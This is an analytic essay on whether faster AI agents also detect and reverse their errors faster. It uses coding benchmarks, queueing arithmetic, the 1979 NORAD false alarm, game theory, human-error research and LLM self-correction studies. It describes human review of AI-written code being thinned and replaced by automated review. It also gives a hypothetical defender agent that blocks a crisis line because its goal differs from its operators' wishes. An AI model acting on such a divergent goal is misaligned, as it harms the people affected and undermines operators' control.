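# Whether faster AI agents also detect and reverse their own errors faster

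## The claim that speed multiplies corrections as well as decisions

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human approval of each one. Agents work much faster than people, and many security writers fear that when agents act against a rival, their mistakes will pile up before anyone can intervene. The counterargument is that the same speed gives agents more chances to check their work and reverse their mistakes.

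Suppose a state runs an automated defender on its government network. At noon, a network in a rival state sends a burst of connection requests to map which machines answer. Such scans arrive all day, but the defender mistakes this one for the start of an attack and blocks all traffic from the rival's network. The next log entries show no attempt to break in. The defender compares them with its earlier classification, finds the mismatch, chooses a remedy and lifts the block at eighteen seconds past noon.

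*Tempo* is the number of decisions the defender carries out per unit of clock time. In one *correction cycle*, the agent checks an action, finds an error, chooses a remedy and carries it out. Here, that means checking the block and lifting it. *Detection* is recognizing that this particular block was wrong. Estimating that one block in a hundred is wrong does not count, because it doesn't identify which one to lift. *Reversal* means restoring the state that would have existed without the error, or something close to it. Lifting the block mostly achieves this, though someone may still have to resend a payment that failed in the meantime. *Exposure time* is the time from the erroneous action to its reversal, which is eighteen seconds here. A human analyst who didn't see the same alert right away might have needed half an hour.

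The well-known essay *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that machines that react at superhuman speed give a military an edge but may leave humans without effective control over what happens in war. *Flash Wars*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), uses the analogy of a financial flash crash, in which one automated system reacts to another and sets off a third. Cyberspace has no physical limits to slow such a chain down. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) identifies 50 sources of systemic risk from an analysis of 86 papers. One of these, in the wording of PromptRiskDB's *High-speed AI operations*, is that fast operation in competitive settings "can lead to errors that are difficult to detect and correct in time".

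Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, expresses the worry as a quantity called "damage potential", the damage a failing system could do before a human operator takes corrective action. It grows with the inherent hazard of the task, the time from failure to correction, the speed of engagements, the amount of ordnance on board and the weapon's reach. In this account, greater speed only adds to the harm, because the human who corrects the failure reacts no faster than before. The counterargument begins by replacing that human with a machine.

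### Engineers on both sides

The people who defend the counterargument most openly build software. Fisher, in *Fail fast, fix faster*, a conference talk of June 2026, argued that once a model is competent enough for a task, the speed of its loop of trying, testing and fixing matters more than its intelligence. His formula for progress is

score = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

where r is the share of the remaining error that each pass removes and n is the number of passes. A fast model that removes 30% per pass, at six seconds a pass, reaches 96% after nine passes, or 54 seconds. The slower and better model on his chart needs three minutes to get to about the same place in three passes.

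Fisher also tested his claim by having models build an interface for approving price quotes. A suite of 47 automated tests, which took about 300 milliseconds to run, reported each failure back to the models. The results appear in Conffab's *Fail fast, fix faster*, the published transcript and slides. Mercury 2, a fast model from Inception Labs, never passed on the first attempt but eventually passed in all ten runs, taking six seconds on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, passed on the first attempt in six of ten runs and averaged 88 seconds. Two small models never passed, however many attempts they made, so Fisher limits his claim to models above a threshold of competence. He also expects the fast loop of testing and correction to break down where feedback is sparse or evaluation is subjective.

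The investor Tunguz makes a similar argument with weaker evidence. A small model on his own machine finished a planning exercise in about two minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5 took more than six, and he used the time saved for an extra round of critique and revision. This was a single comparison, judged by Claude, and he acknowledges that the slower model may be the better choice for complex codebases.

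Zechner (2026), who created an agent framework himself (Willison, 2026), denies the claim in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*. He argues that a person can put only so many errors into a codebase in a day, and when they hurt enough, someone cleans them up. A group of agents has no such limit, and by the time the errors hurt, the architecture can no longer take new features and the tests the agents wrote are as doubtful as the code. Past errors also make the next correction harder, because an agent has to find all the relevant code before it can repair something, and the larger the codebase, the smaller the share it finds. Fisher's formula holds r constant, but on Zechner's account r falls as the mess grows.

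The two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest. Zechner recommends agents for tasks in which the agent can evaluate its own work, and that is when Fisher's loop does better. They differ over how much real work is of this kind. A reply on Zenity's engineering blog accepts Zechner's diagnosis but rejects his advice to slow down.

There is also evidence against trading capability for speed. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) compared ninety agent runs that built the same application from one specification, and the model's capability tier dominated the results. This weakens Fisher's argument less than it seems to, since he concedes that slower models do better on the first try. His argument depends on wrong tries having minor consequences, and in Fisher's benchmark they had none. Nobody used the faulty versions, so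 there was nothing to undo, and no rival was watching.

### Four premises

A network defender has none of those comforts. To carry the argument over from the test bench to a conflict, its defenders need four premises:

1. Checks speed up as much as decisions do.
2. The checks find the errors.
3. The agent can undo the errors it finds.
4. It undoes them before anyone else acts on them.

Software teams have already had trouble checking code as fast as AI writes it. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) notes that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, but that reviewing now takes longer, and one open-source project had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting. Ronacher reasons that if the machine writes the code, the machine had better review it at the same time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software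 firm that did roughly this, where management had set out to double output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) grew 3.1-fold, while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. Substantive human review fell from 39% to 21% of pull requests, and within months automated review covered more of them than people did.

Checks can therefore keep pace when machines do them, but it is less clear whether these checks found the errors. He and colleagues estimate that pull requests reverting an earlier change rose 1.4-fold per developer, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. This could mean that each change contained fewer errors or that a smaller share of errors was caught, and the count of reverts is not enough to tell which. Because reverts miss many defects and incidents, He and colleagues claim only that quality did not suddenly drop.

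The United Nations University (UNU) most directly denies that errors can be undone, saying that nobody can correct an AI system's errors mid-mission when it is inside a cruise missile or a submarine. If a system wrongly blocks a network, the defender can lift the block, but a rival may already have taken it for a deliberate act. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, examines this route to escalation for automated systems in general.

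### How many errors are live at once

Grant all four premises, and the argument has a best case that simple arithmetic can state. Call an error live from the moment the agent commits it until the moment of reversal. Then, on average,

live errors = decisions per hour × error rate × exposure time in hours

This is Little's law from queueing theory: the average number of customers in a shop equals the number who arrive per hour times the average number of hours each one stays.

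An agent that makes 10 decisions an hour, gets 1% of them wrong and takes 30 minutes to fix each error has 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05 unfixed errors on average. If everything happens a hundred times faster, the agent makes 1,000 decisions an hour, still gets 1% wrong, and fixes each error in 18 seconds, or 0.005 hours. The average is still 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.05, so an observer checking at a random moment is no more likely to find the fast agent in error than the slow one.

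| | Slow agent | Decisions and corrections 100 times faster | Decisions 100 times faster, corrections 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per hour | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors per hour | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Exposure time | 30 minutes | 18 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Live errors on average | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The last column shows how much the result depends on decisions and corrections speeding up equally. If correction speeds up less than decision-making, live errors rise by the ratio of the two speedups, and any part of the correction delay that depends on outside evidence may not shrink at all. But if probes arrive ten times an hour regardless of the defender's speed, a faster defender makes no more decisions than before but corrects its errors sooner, so live errors drop to 0.0005. The rate is unlikely to stay fixed in a conflict between two fast agents, because each agent's action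 gives the other something new to decide.

The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays at 1%. Google's DORA programme, which surveys software teams every year, gives some reason to doubt this. Google Cloud (2025) reports that AI adoption is still associated with less stable software delivery. DORA measures stability by the share of deployments that fail and the share that are unplanned repairs (RedMonk, *DORA 2025*, 2025), so higher volume alone would not change either share. However, the data are self-reported and the link is a correlation. DORA's Nathen Harvey also told TechTarget (2025) that it is no surprise to see throughput improve before stability does.

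The same survey provides the best real-world support for the counterargument. In its errata, DORA interprets a rise in performance despite a rise in instability as "risk compensation", because a software platform can make recovery fast and easy, so teams that have one can tolerate breaking things more often.

The comparison also depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the checks find every error. Errors that no check finds stay live indefinitely and accumulate. If the checks miss one in ten, the slow agent adds 0.01 permanent errors an hour and the fast one adds 1. After a day, the slow agent has 0.24 and the fast one has 24, both well above the 0.05 in the table. The second assumption is that an average describes the situation well. Scharre observes that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be in every identical weapon, and a flaw in the defender's rule for recognising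 scans would likewise produce wrong blocks in batches. Allspaw (2010), in *MTTR is more important than MTBF (for most types of F)*, argued that recovering quickly matters more than failing less often. In 2017 he added a correction to the post, saying that averaging repair times makes no sense because incidents are not comparable in that way.

### Harm per error and harm per unit of exposure

A constant number of live errors does not mean constant harm. Some harm grows with the time an error lasts, like the traffic that a blocked network loses. Other harm falls due once per error, however short the error is. With both kinds,

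harm per hour = errors per hour × (a + b × exposure time)

where a is the harm that each error does once and b is the harm per hour of exposure. Say a wrong block costs the rival 1,000 units for every hour it lasts, plus 50 units once, for the alarm it triggers and the staff who have to look into it. The slow agent then does 50 units of harm an hour through duration and 5 through alarms. The fast agent does the same 50 through duration and 500 through alarms. Each of its errors is ten times less harmful (55 units instead of 550), there are a hundred times as many of them, and total harm rises tenfold.

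Maintenance engineers know that a machine can fail often and still have high availability if repairs are quick. Fabrico compares a machine that fails every 2,000 hours and takes six hours to repair with one that fails every 200 hours and takes 0.6 hours. Both are available 99.7% of the time, but the crew has to repair the second ten times as often. Allspaw made an exception to his rule for failures such as accidental data loss, which he thought should never happen. Such failures do all their harm at once, so quick recovery doesn't reduce it.

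A good defense of the counterargument is that harm often has a threshold. If nobody on the rival's side notices a block that lasts under a minute, the fast agent's errors set off no alarms, while every half-hour error by the slow agent does, so the fast agent does much better. This defense fails if the rival also runs an automated system that reacts within a second, because any single block might then provoke it. If errors are independent, the slow agent has about a 10% chance of making at least one in a given hour, while the fast agent is nearly certain to make one.

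Whether an agent's checks keep up with its decisions depends on which parts of a correction a faster machine shortens. Whether those checks find the errors depends on what the agent can detect in its own work and what repeated checking and revision add. Whether the agent can then undo an error depends on what reversing the action takes. Whether it can do so in time depends on how soon an opponent reacts, what a correction can still achieve after that, and which delays and rules hold back a response.

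## Which parts of correction get faster

A faster machine shortens only part of a correction. *Computing time* is the part of a delay that shrinks when the machine speeds up. *Waiting time* is the part that the outside world sets, such as the minutes before a piece of evidence arrives, and faster hardware does nothing to it. If a correction takes c minutes of computing and w minutes of waiting, a machine k times faster finishes it in

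c/k + w

minutes. However large k gets, the correction still takes at least w minutes. Computer scientists know the same limit as Amdahl's law, which caps what a program gains from extra processors when part of it has to run in sequence.

If the agent that needs 30 minutes to fix an error spends 27 of them computing and 3 waiting, a machine a hundred times faster cuts the computing to 16 seconds but doesn't shorten the waiting. Decisions become a hundred times faster but corrections only nine times, so the average number of uncorrected errors rises about elevenfold. Making the machine another ten times faster takes only 15 seconds off each correction, while errors come ten times as often. Whether corrections keep up with decisions therefore depends on how much of a correction is waiting, which differs from step to step.

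### Five steps, from rereading to approval

An agent needs only computing time to reread its own reasoning, because everything else it needs is already in memory. It therefore rereads twice as fast on hardware that is twice as fast, but rereading gives it no new information about the world.

Running a software test is mostly computing. Fisher's models, for example, ran 47 tests in 300 milliseconds. Other tests take a fixed amount of time however fast the agent is. For example, checking that a repaired server can run for a day without crashing requires running it for a day.

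A query to a second sensor takes milliseconds, but the sensor can't confirm an event until it can detect it. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, US satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet attack, and early-warning radars gave about 15. On those figures, a radar could not confirm a satellite's detection until 10 to 15 minutes later, when the missiles came into its view. That interval depends on the speed of the missiles, so a faster computer would not shorten it.

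Waiting to see what the other side does can take even longer. The network defender in the earlier example lifted its block after eighteen seconds because its log contained no attempt to break in. Suppose that real attackers follow up a scan at a random moment, after an hour on average. The chance that an attacker stays silent for the first eighteen seconds is then e^(−18/3600), or 99.5%. A harmless scanner stays silent too, so the silence was almost no evidence that the scanner was harmless. The defender would have had to watch for about 2.3 hours before silence became ten times less likely from an attacker than from a harmless scanner. If attackers instead follow up after five seconds on average, only 3% are still silent after eighteen seconds, and lifting the block is reasonable.

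So how long the defender has to watch depends on how fast the attacker moves. This partly supports the counterargument, because a rival that automates its attacks also shortens the defender's wait. But a patient attacker can deliberately lengthen it.

The last step is approval by a person, who has to notice the request, read it and decide. A faster agent sends requests more often but doesn't speed up this step.

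### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on the live displays of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. According to the National Security Archive, software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow passed into the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, which the Archive calls a distortion.

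The best record of the timing is a report that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded it to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and the government has since declassified it. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was spurious, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. Within sixty seconds, officers at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon's command center noticed signs that the attack was not real, because they received data directly from the sensors as well as from NORAD. The satellites and radars were working, but they had detected no launches and no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles approaching.

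Meanwhile the Pentagon's duty officer had called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, its members concluded that the threat was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, with the test data running for three of them, and another National Security Archive briefing book also gives eight. The figures may differ because Brown timed the conference's conclusion and the Foundation timed NORAD's own assessment.

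Whichever figure is right, evidence against the attack began to arrive within the first minute, and people spent the remaining minutes comparing it and agreeing on what it meant. A program with access to the same sensor data could probably have found the contradiction in seconds, so this case supports the counterargument better than its reputation suggests. Without that access, a program rereading NORAD's display would have found the same 200 missiles each time, however fast it read. And if the satellites had been out of service, nobody could have ruled out an attack by land-based missiles until the radars had had time to detect them.

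In a memoir that the Archive quotes, the former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Verification took about that long, so each minute mattered. Gates was describing a night when an aide woke Brzezinski to report some 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. The Archive places that call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Kimball also writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert in November, whereas Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post did take off, but the president was not aboard.

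Finding the cause of such a fault can take far longer than recognizing that the warning is false. On 3 June 1980, NORAD's computers began to send messages with stray 2s in place of zeros, which falsely reported 2 incoming missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and commanders called off further action when the sensors showed nothing. NORAD kept the computers running for three days to isolate the error. On 6 June the fault came back, and the bomber crews took the same precautions again. Engineers suspected a 46-cent chip, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown had to tell President Carter that they could not get it to fail again in tests. Until an intermittent fault recurs, a faster machine has little to analyze.

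### Approval when output doubles

Human review did not keep pace as AI sped up coding at the firm that He and colleagues studied. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

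The remaining human reviews did not get faster either. Pull requests that the firm labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The firm kept pace by letting many changes skip human review, and late in the study it began approving some automatically. Skipping human review removes waiting time from the correction cycle, but it also removes the chance for a reviewer to catch errors.

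Other organizations show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. The drop is much larger among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only repositories that were active throughout.

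With thinner review at He's firm, one indicator of quality, the share of pull requests that developers merged (accepted into the shared code), fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. Another indicator, the share of pull requests that were reverts, declined slightly.

This is good evidence against a surge of breakage that people notice and undo within a few months, but the same revert rate can occur with very different numbers of uncaught errors. Suppose developers revert 20 faulty changes in every 1,000. They have missed 20 errors if 40 of the changes were faulty, but 180 if 200 were.

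The rate also leaves out time. Reverting a change adds one to the count whether it happens after ten minutes or ten weeks. The two delays that He and colleagues measured both end when a pull request is merged or closed, so neither captures exposure time, which is how long an accepted error stayed in the code. Without exposure time, nobody can say whether correction kept up.

He and colleagues also found that, at the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. This could be a bad sign, because developers may have been repairing new defects rather than clearing old ones, but the researchers had no issue-tracker data to tell which. They found that, after one or two weeks, developers were no more likely to have followed an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature.

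### Judging a partner on one signal or on ten

Up to this point, a faster check has at worst been useless. In a contest it can do harm, because the other side knows that it is under observation and adapts to how its conduct will be judged. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, analyzed a game in which partners repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each can gain in the short run by cheating. They separated three changes that people tend to lump together as "faster" or "more patient" play:

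- a lower interest rate, so that future gains count for more today
- a shorter period during which each partner has to stick to an action
- a shorter lag before the partners receive the information that has accumulated

When partners see each other's actions perfectly, all three changes reduce the profit from cheating relative to the value of the future cooperation it puts at risk. A partner who cheats profits until the other finds out and responds. If this takes a day instead of a week, the profit is a seventh as large, while future cooperation is worth as much as before. A lower interest rate leaves the profit unchanged and makes future cooperation worth more.

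When partners see only noisy signals of each other's actions, lowering the interest rate no longer has the same effect as shortening periods or speeding up reports. A lower interest rate still makes more cooperation possible, but if the rate is already small, shorter periods and quicker reports always make less cooperation possible.

*Cooperative Institutions* (Evdokimov and Rahman, 2014) describes an experiment whose numbers help show why. In each round, two partners earn 15 points each if both cooperate. A partner who cheats a cooperator earns 20, and the cooperator gets nothing. Neither sees the other's choice, but both see a public signal that is bad a quarter of the time if both cooperate and half the time if either cheats.

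Suppose the partners judge each other after every signal and stop cooperating for a while after a bad one, which loses both of them points. Cheating gains 5 points but raises the chance of this punishment from 25% to 50%, so the punishment must take away at least 20 points to deter it. Honest partners also trigger it in a quarter of all rounds, so they lose at least 5 points a round on average and keep at most 10 of their 15.

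If each partner sticks to one action for ten rounds, and they punish only when at least five of the ten signals are bad, honest partners fail the test 7.8% of the time and a cheat fails it 62.3% of the time. Cheating for ten rounds gains 50 points and raises the chance of punishment by 54.5 percentage points, so the punishment must take away about 92 points to deter cheating. Honest partners lose those points in 7.8% of the ten-round blocks, an average of 0.7 points a round.

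| | Judging on one signal | Judging on ten signals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that honest partners fail the test | 25% | 7.8% |
| Chance that a cheat fails it | 50% | 62.3% |
| Chance that honest partners fail at least once in ten rounds | 94% | 7.8% |
| Points per round that honest partners keep, out of 15 | 10 | 14.3 |

These figures ignore discounting within the ten rounds. If the partners can change their actions every round but still receive the signals in batches of ten, a similar calculation gives 13.7 points.

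A single agent checking its own work can collect ten signals before judging them, and seeing some early never hurts it. Two fast partners could also wait for ten signals, but seeing each one as it arrives can let them cheat. If the first six are good, the block can no longer contain five bad ones, so either partner can cheat in the last four rounds without risk. Batched reports prevent this by keeping the partners from knowing when they are safe. Being able to act on partial information hurts fast partners because they can't credibly promise not to.

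### Which signals survive frequent checking

Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, asked what happens as the time between checks shrinks toward zero. In their game, one lasting player faces a series of short-lived opponents, and the best payoff that this player can sustain falls short of full cooperation by

g × p/(q − p)

where g is the gain from cheating, p is the chance of punishment after honest play and q is the chance after cheating. With g = 5, p = 0.25 and q = 0.5, the loss is 5 points, as in the table. What matters is how the ratio of q to p behaves as the checks become more frequent, and this depends on the kind of signal.

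Some signals are rare events that cheating makes more likely, such as an intrusion alarm. Shortening the interval between checks makes an alarm in any one interval less likely, but by the same proportion for honest players and cheats, so an alarm is still equally strong evidence of cheating. Some cooperation can survive even very frequent checks if alarms are sufficiently more likely under cheating than under honest play. Other signals are rare events that honest play makes more likely, such as a successful joint operation. A second without one is normal for honest players and cheats alike, so cooperation collapses when checks are very frequent. The defender that drew a conclusion from eighteen seconds of silence had this problem.

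A third kind of signal is the sum of many small events, like the total traffic on a network. Very frequent checks again destroy cooperation if cheating changes only the average level, but nearly full cooperation is possible if cheating also makes the total even slightly more erratic.

The theory applies only where a punishment hurts both sides, or at least doesn't benefit the side that imposes it. If the suspected cheat can compensate the other partner, a mistaken verdict transfers points rather than destroying them, so noise does less damage. States in a conflict rarely have such an arrangement, and a wrongly imposed block usually leaves both sides worse off.

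### Fast reactions to visible actions

Experiments show how much speed can help when there is no noise. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) paired students anonymously for 60-second games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Two players who cooperated for the full minute earned 10 points each, and a player who cooperated throughout with a defector earned nothing. In the continuous version, players could switch at any moment and saw the other's switch within 50 milliseconds. Another version divided the minute into eight rounds, and players saw the other's choice only after each round. In the one-shot version, they saw it only when the minute was over.

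The table gives the share of the minute that the median pair spent in mutual cooperation, after the students had twelve games to learn.

| Points for defecting against a cooperator | Points each if both defect | Continuous | Eight rounds | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Students responded to a defection after a median of 0.62 seconds. In the second row of the table, defecting earns 8 points per minute more than cooperating, so 0.62 seconds of it gains 0.08 points, or less than half a cent at the experiment's exchange rate. With eight rounds, the same move gains a full point. Quick responses also meant that players lost little by offering cooperation, since they could withdraw an unanswered offer within a second or so. When someone broke off cooperation before the last ten seconds,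 the pair eventually resumed it in 85% of cases.

Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of rounds from 2 to 60 and found that cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the forced delay shrank. Their model predicts this. If x is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, y the payoff when both defect and τ the reaction delay as a fraction of the minute, the median pair should cooperate for a share

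1 − √2 × x × τ/(10 − y)

of the time. For the second row this gives 96% in continuous play and 47% with eight rounds, against the observed 89% and 50%. The model assumes that players don't mind falling slightly short of their best possible payoff. Strict reasoning backward from the last second would have them defect from the start, and most of them did in fact defect only in the last few seconds.

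Friedman and Oprea's students could always tell when a partner had defected. Evdokimov and Rahman put students in a comparably fast game, with rounds of 0.15 seconds, but showed them only a noisy signal. Some saw it continuously and others in 15-second batches. In theory, batching should have raised the highest joint payoff a pair could sustain from 20 points a round to more than 29, out of a possible 30. But students earned significantly more when they saw the signal continuously. Slowing the rounds to one second made no significant difference.

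This is a single draft paper, but it should lower confidence that the theory predicts behavior. Pearce and colleagues describe the best that perfectly coordinated players could achieve, whereas students first have to learn to cooperate, which frequent feedback may make easier. When Evdokimov and Rahman let the students tell each other their strategies and gave them the signal without delay, pairs earned more than the theoretical maximum of 20, so they cannot have been playing as the theory assumes. Neither experiment included software agents, which might behave like the players in the theory or like the students.

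Speed helps the network defender most with events that both sides can see, such as a block. Traffic stops when a block goes up and resumes when it comes down, so a rival that notices within a second can respond to a lifted block within a second. The purpose of a scan is not visible. The defender can still query every sensor at once to look for it, but if the answer depends on ten log entries that arrive one a minute, the defender has to wait ten minutes however fast its hardware is.

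## Which errors an agent can find in its own work

After the ten log entries arrive, the defender still has to notice that they contradict what it did. The counterargument's second premise is that checks find the errors. Every check compares an action with something else, and what the agent needs for this depends on the kind of error.

A *self-detectable error* is an error the agent can find with the information and abilities it already has. A faster agent finds such errors sooner. Finding other errors requires new information, usually from an *external check*, which tests an action against something the agent did not produce, such as a program run, a second sensor or another party's record.

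### Slips, false beliefs and wrong purposes

A *slip* is an action that differs from what the agent intended. Suppose the defender decides to block one machine on the rival's network but writes a rule that blocks all 65,536 addresses in the same range. It can find this error by comparing the rule with its decision, both of which it has in memory. Forgetting to lift a block at the planned time is also a slip, of a kind that psychologists call a lapse. Lapses can be harder to notice because there is no new action to inspect.

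A *false belief error* is an action that follows correctly from a mistaken belief about the situation. When the defender mistakes a routine scan for the start of an attack and blocks the rival's network, the rule matches the decision, and the decision makes sense given the belief. To find the error, the defender has to compare its belief with evidence of what the rival was doing. The error is self-detectable if the defender's log already contains such evidence, but not if an attacker and a harmless scanner would have left the same entries.

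An *error of purpose* is an action that serves the agent's goal when that goal differs from what its principal (the person or organization it acts for) wanted. Suppose the operators tell the defender to keep intruders out, and it blocks the two governments' crisis line because any open connection is a possible way in. The blocking rule matches the defender's decision, and its belief about open connections is true. To find the error, the defender would have to compare its goal with the operators' wishes, which it may know only from an instruction that didn't mention the line. Even if it can work out that they would object, its goal gives it no reason to lift the block.

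### Who catches pilots' errors

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason predicted that people would notice slips and lapses quickly but would often need someone else to point out their mistakes. He used "mistake" to mean an error in forming an intention rather than in carrying it out, which includes most false belief errors. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reviewed the laboratory evidence for this prediction and then examined the prediction using pilots' reports.

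The laboratory evidence mostly supports Reason. Allwood (1984) had sixteen people solve two statistics problems while thinking aloud. They caught 87% of their errors in carrying out a step but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method. Rizzo and colleagues (1987) found a less consistent gap among sixteen people searching a database. In one set of tasks, people caught 84% of their slips and lapses and 82% of their mistakes on unfamiliar problems. In another set, they caught 95% and 68%.

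The way people noticed their errors differed more clearly between types of error. In the set of tasks with the small gap, people suddenly recognized 72% of their slips and lapses, but they caught 57% of their mistakes on unfamiliar problems because a result looked strange. An agent that finds errors from strange results has to act and wait for the results before it can notice them.

Alexander analyzed 245 reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of incidents. Two researchers classified each error and, where the report allowed, recorded who caught it.

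| Who caught the error | Slips | Lapses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made it | 14% | 26% | 19% |
| The other crew member | 26% | 16% | 22% |
| Air traffic control | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| Other ground staff | 0% | 6% | 3% |

The differences between the columns are not statistically significant, so the table does not support the idea that pilots catch slips more easily than mistakes. Alexander still believes they do, because slips made up only 20% of the incidents. She thinks pilots correct most slips before anything worth reporting happens. That is plausible, but testing it would require knowing how many slips pilots make.

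The database probably also overstates the role of controllers, since pilots tend to file reports to gain immunity for violations that a controller has already seen. Observers can find errors that no database contains. In a hospital study by Barker (1962), which Alexander also describes, an observer counted 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who had noticed none of them. Barker's team estimated that about 51,000 such errors happened in a year when staff filed 36 reports.

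One of Alexander's results goes against Reason's prediction. Pilots caught 12 of the 24 errors they made while working out a solution to an unfamiliar problem, but only 3 of the 29 they made by misapplying a familiar rule. Alexander suggests that people look for signs of failure when they are improvising, because they feel unsure, but feel no need to when they are following a familiar rule. The numbers are small, but if she is right, confidence affects whether people catch their errors more than difficulty does. A defender that sorts thousands of scans a day by the same rule is in the same position as the pilots who applied a familiar rule.

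### Why a wrong picture survives new evidence

In one of the incidents, a controller cleared an aircraft to descend to 8,000 feet. The captain understood this but entered 3,000 into the altitude alert system, which was a slip. If he had misheard the clearance as 3,000, he would have entered the same number, but comparing it with his intention would not have revealed the error. Alexander points out that a pilot who misunderstands a clearance also knows too little about the surrounding traffic to realize that his version makes no sense. The controller, or the other pilot who heard the exchange, is much more likely to find the error.

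People who misunderstand a situation often receive evidence against their view, but they can usually explain it away. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied nuclear plant crews in 38 simulator runs. In some runs, a relief valve leaked while the crew was trying to restore the plant's cooling. Both the leak and the crew's efforts cooled the plant, so the crew could attribute much of the leak's effect on the instruments to their own actions.

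Most crews nevertheless realized that the cooldown could not explain everything, and they found the leak. Some also caught their own errors by asking whether they were still following the right written procedure. But in every scenario at least one crew, or roughly one in ten, had difficulty identifying the problem and responding to it. Crews differed in how actively they tried to explain unexpected readings and in whether they tried to account for all the symptoms at once.

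These results are more encouraging than those in the earlier literature. Alexander cites research suggesting that problem-solving errors are the hardest to notice, including work by Woods, who also studied nuclear plants. She describes an experiment in which 36 marine engineers dealt with faults in a simulated supertanker engine room. The engineers sometimes missed an error because what they saw partly matched what they expected and they did not look for contrary evidence.

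An agent can even become more confident in a wrong belief after seeing evidence against it. Suppose the defender puts the odds of an attack at 4 to 1 and then receives three log entries, each twice as likely to come from a harmless scanner as from an attacker. Each entry should halve the odds, leaving them at 1 to 2, or a 33% chance of an attack.

Now suppose the defender labels each entry with its likelier explanation before weighing it. After the first entry, an attack is still the likelier explanation, at 2 to 1, so the defender labels the entry as part of the attack. If it then treats the label as evidence and doubles its original odds, they rise to 8 to 1. Treating the next two entries the same way raises the odds to 16 to 1 and then 32 to 1. The defender is now 97% sure of an attack, even though the three entries should have changed its mind.

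A faster defender reaches this wrong conclusion sooner, but it can also keep the original log entries and weigh them again without the labels, which takes only computing time. Speed therefore helps an agent correct false beliefs when the log already contains evidence against them and the agent goes back to it.

### The same error as a model's own and as a user's

Many AI agents run on language models, and researchers have tested whether these models notice their own errors. In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model revises its own output without tools, new evidence or outside feedback. Skepticism about it goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), in which Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, criticize the answer and revise it. The revised answers were often worse.

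A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better or because it doesn't use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. One example gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model corrected this answer and explained why when it came from the user, but when the same words began its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting them.

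Tsui defines a model's blind spot as

1 − (share of errors overcome in its own reply)/(share overcome in a user's message)

where overcoming an error means reaching the right final answer despite it. The tests ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Across 14 openly available models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, so for every 100 errors that a typical model overcame in a user's message, it overcame only about 35 of the same errors in its own reply. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through long intermediate steps before it answers. Two commercial models from Anthropic also had a blind spot, of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

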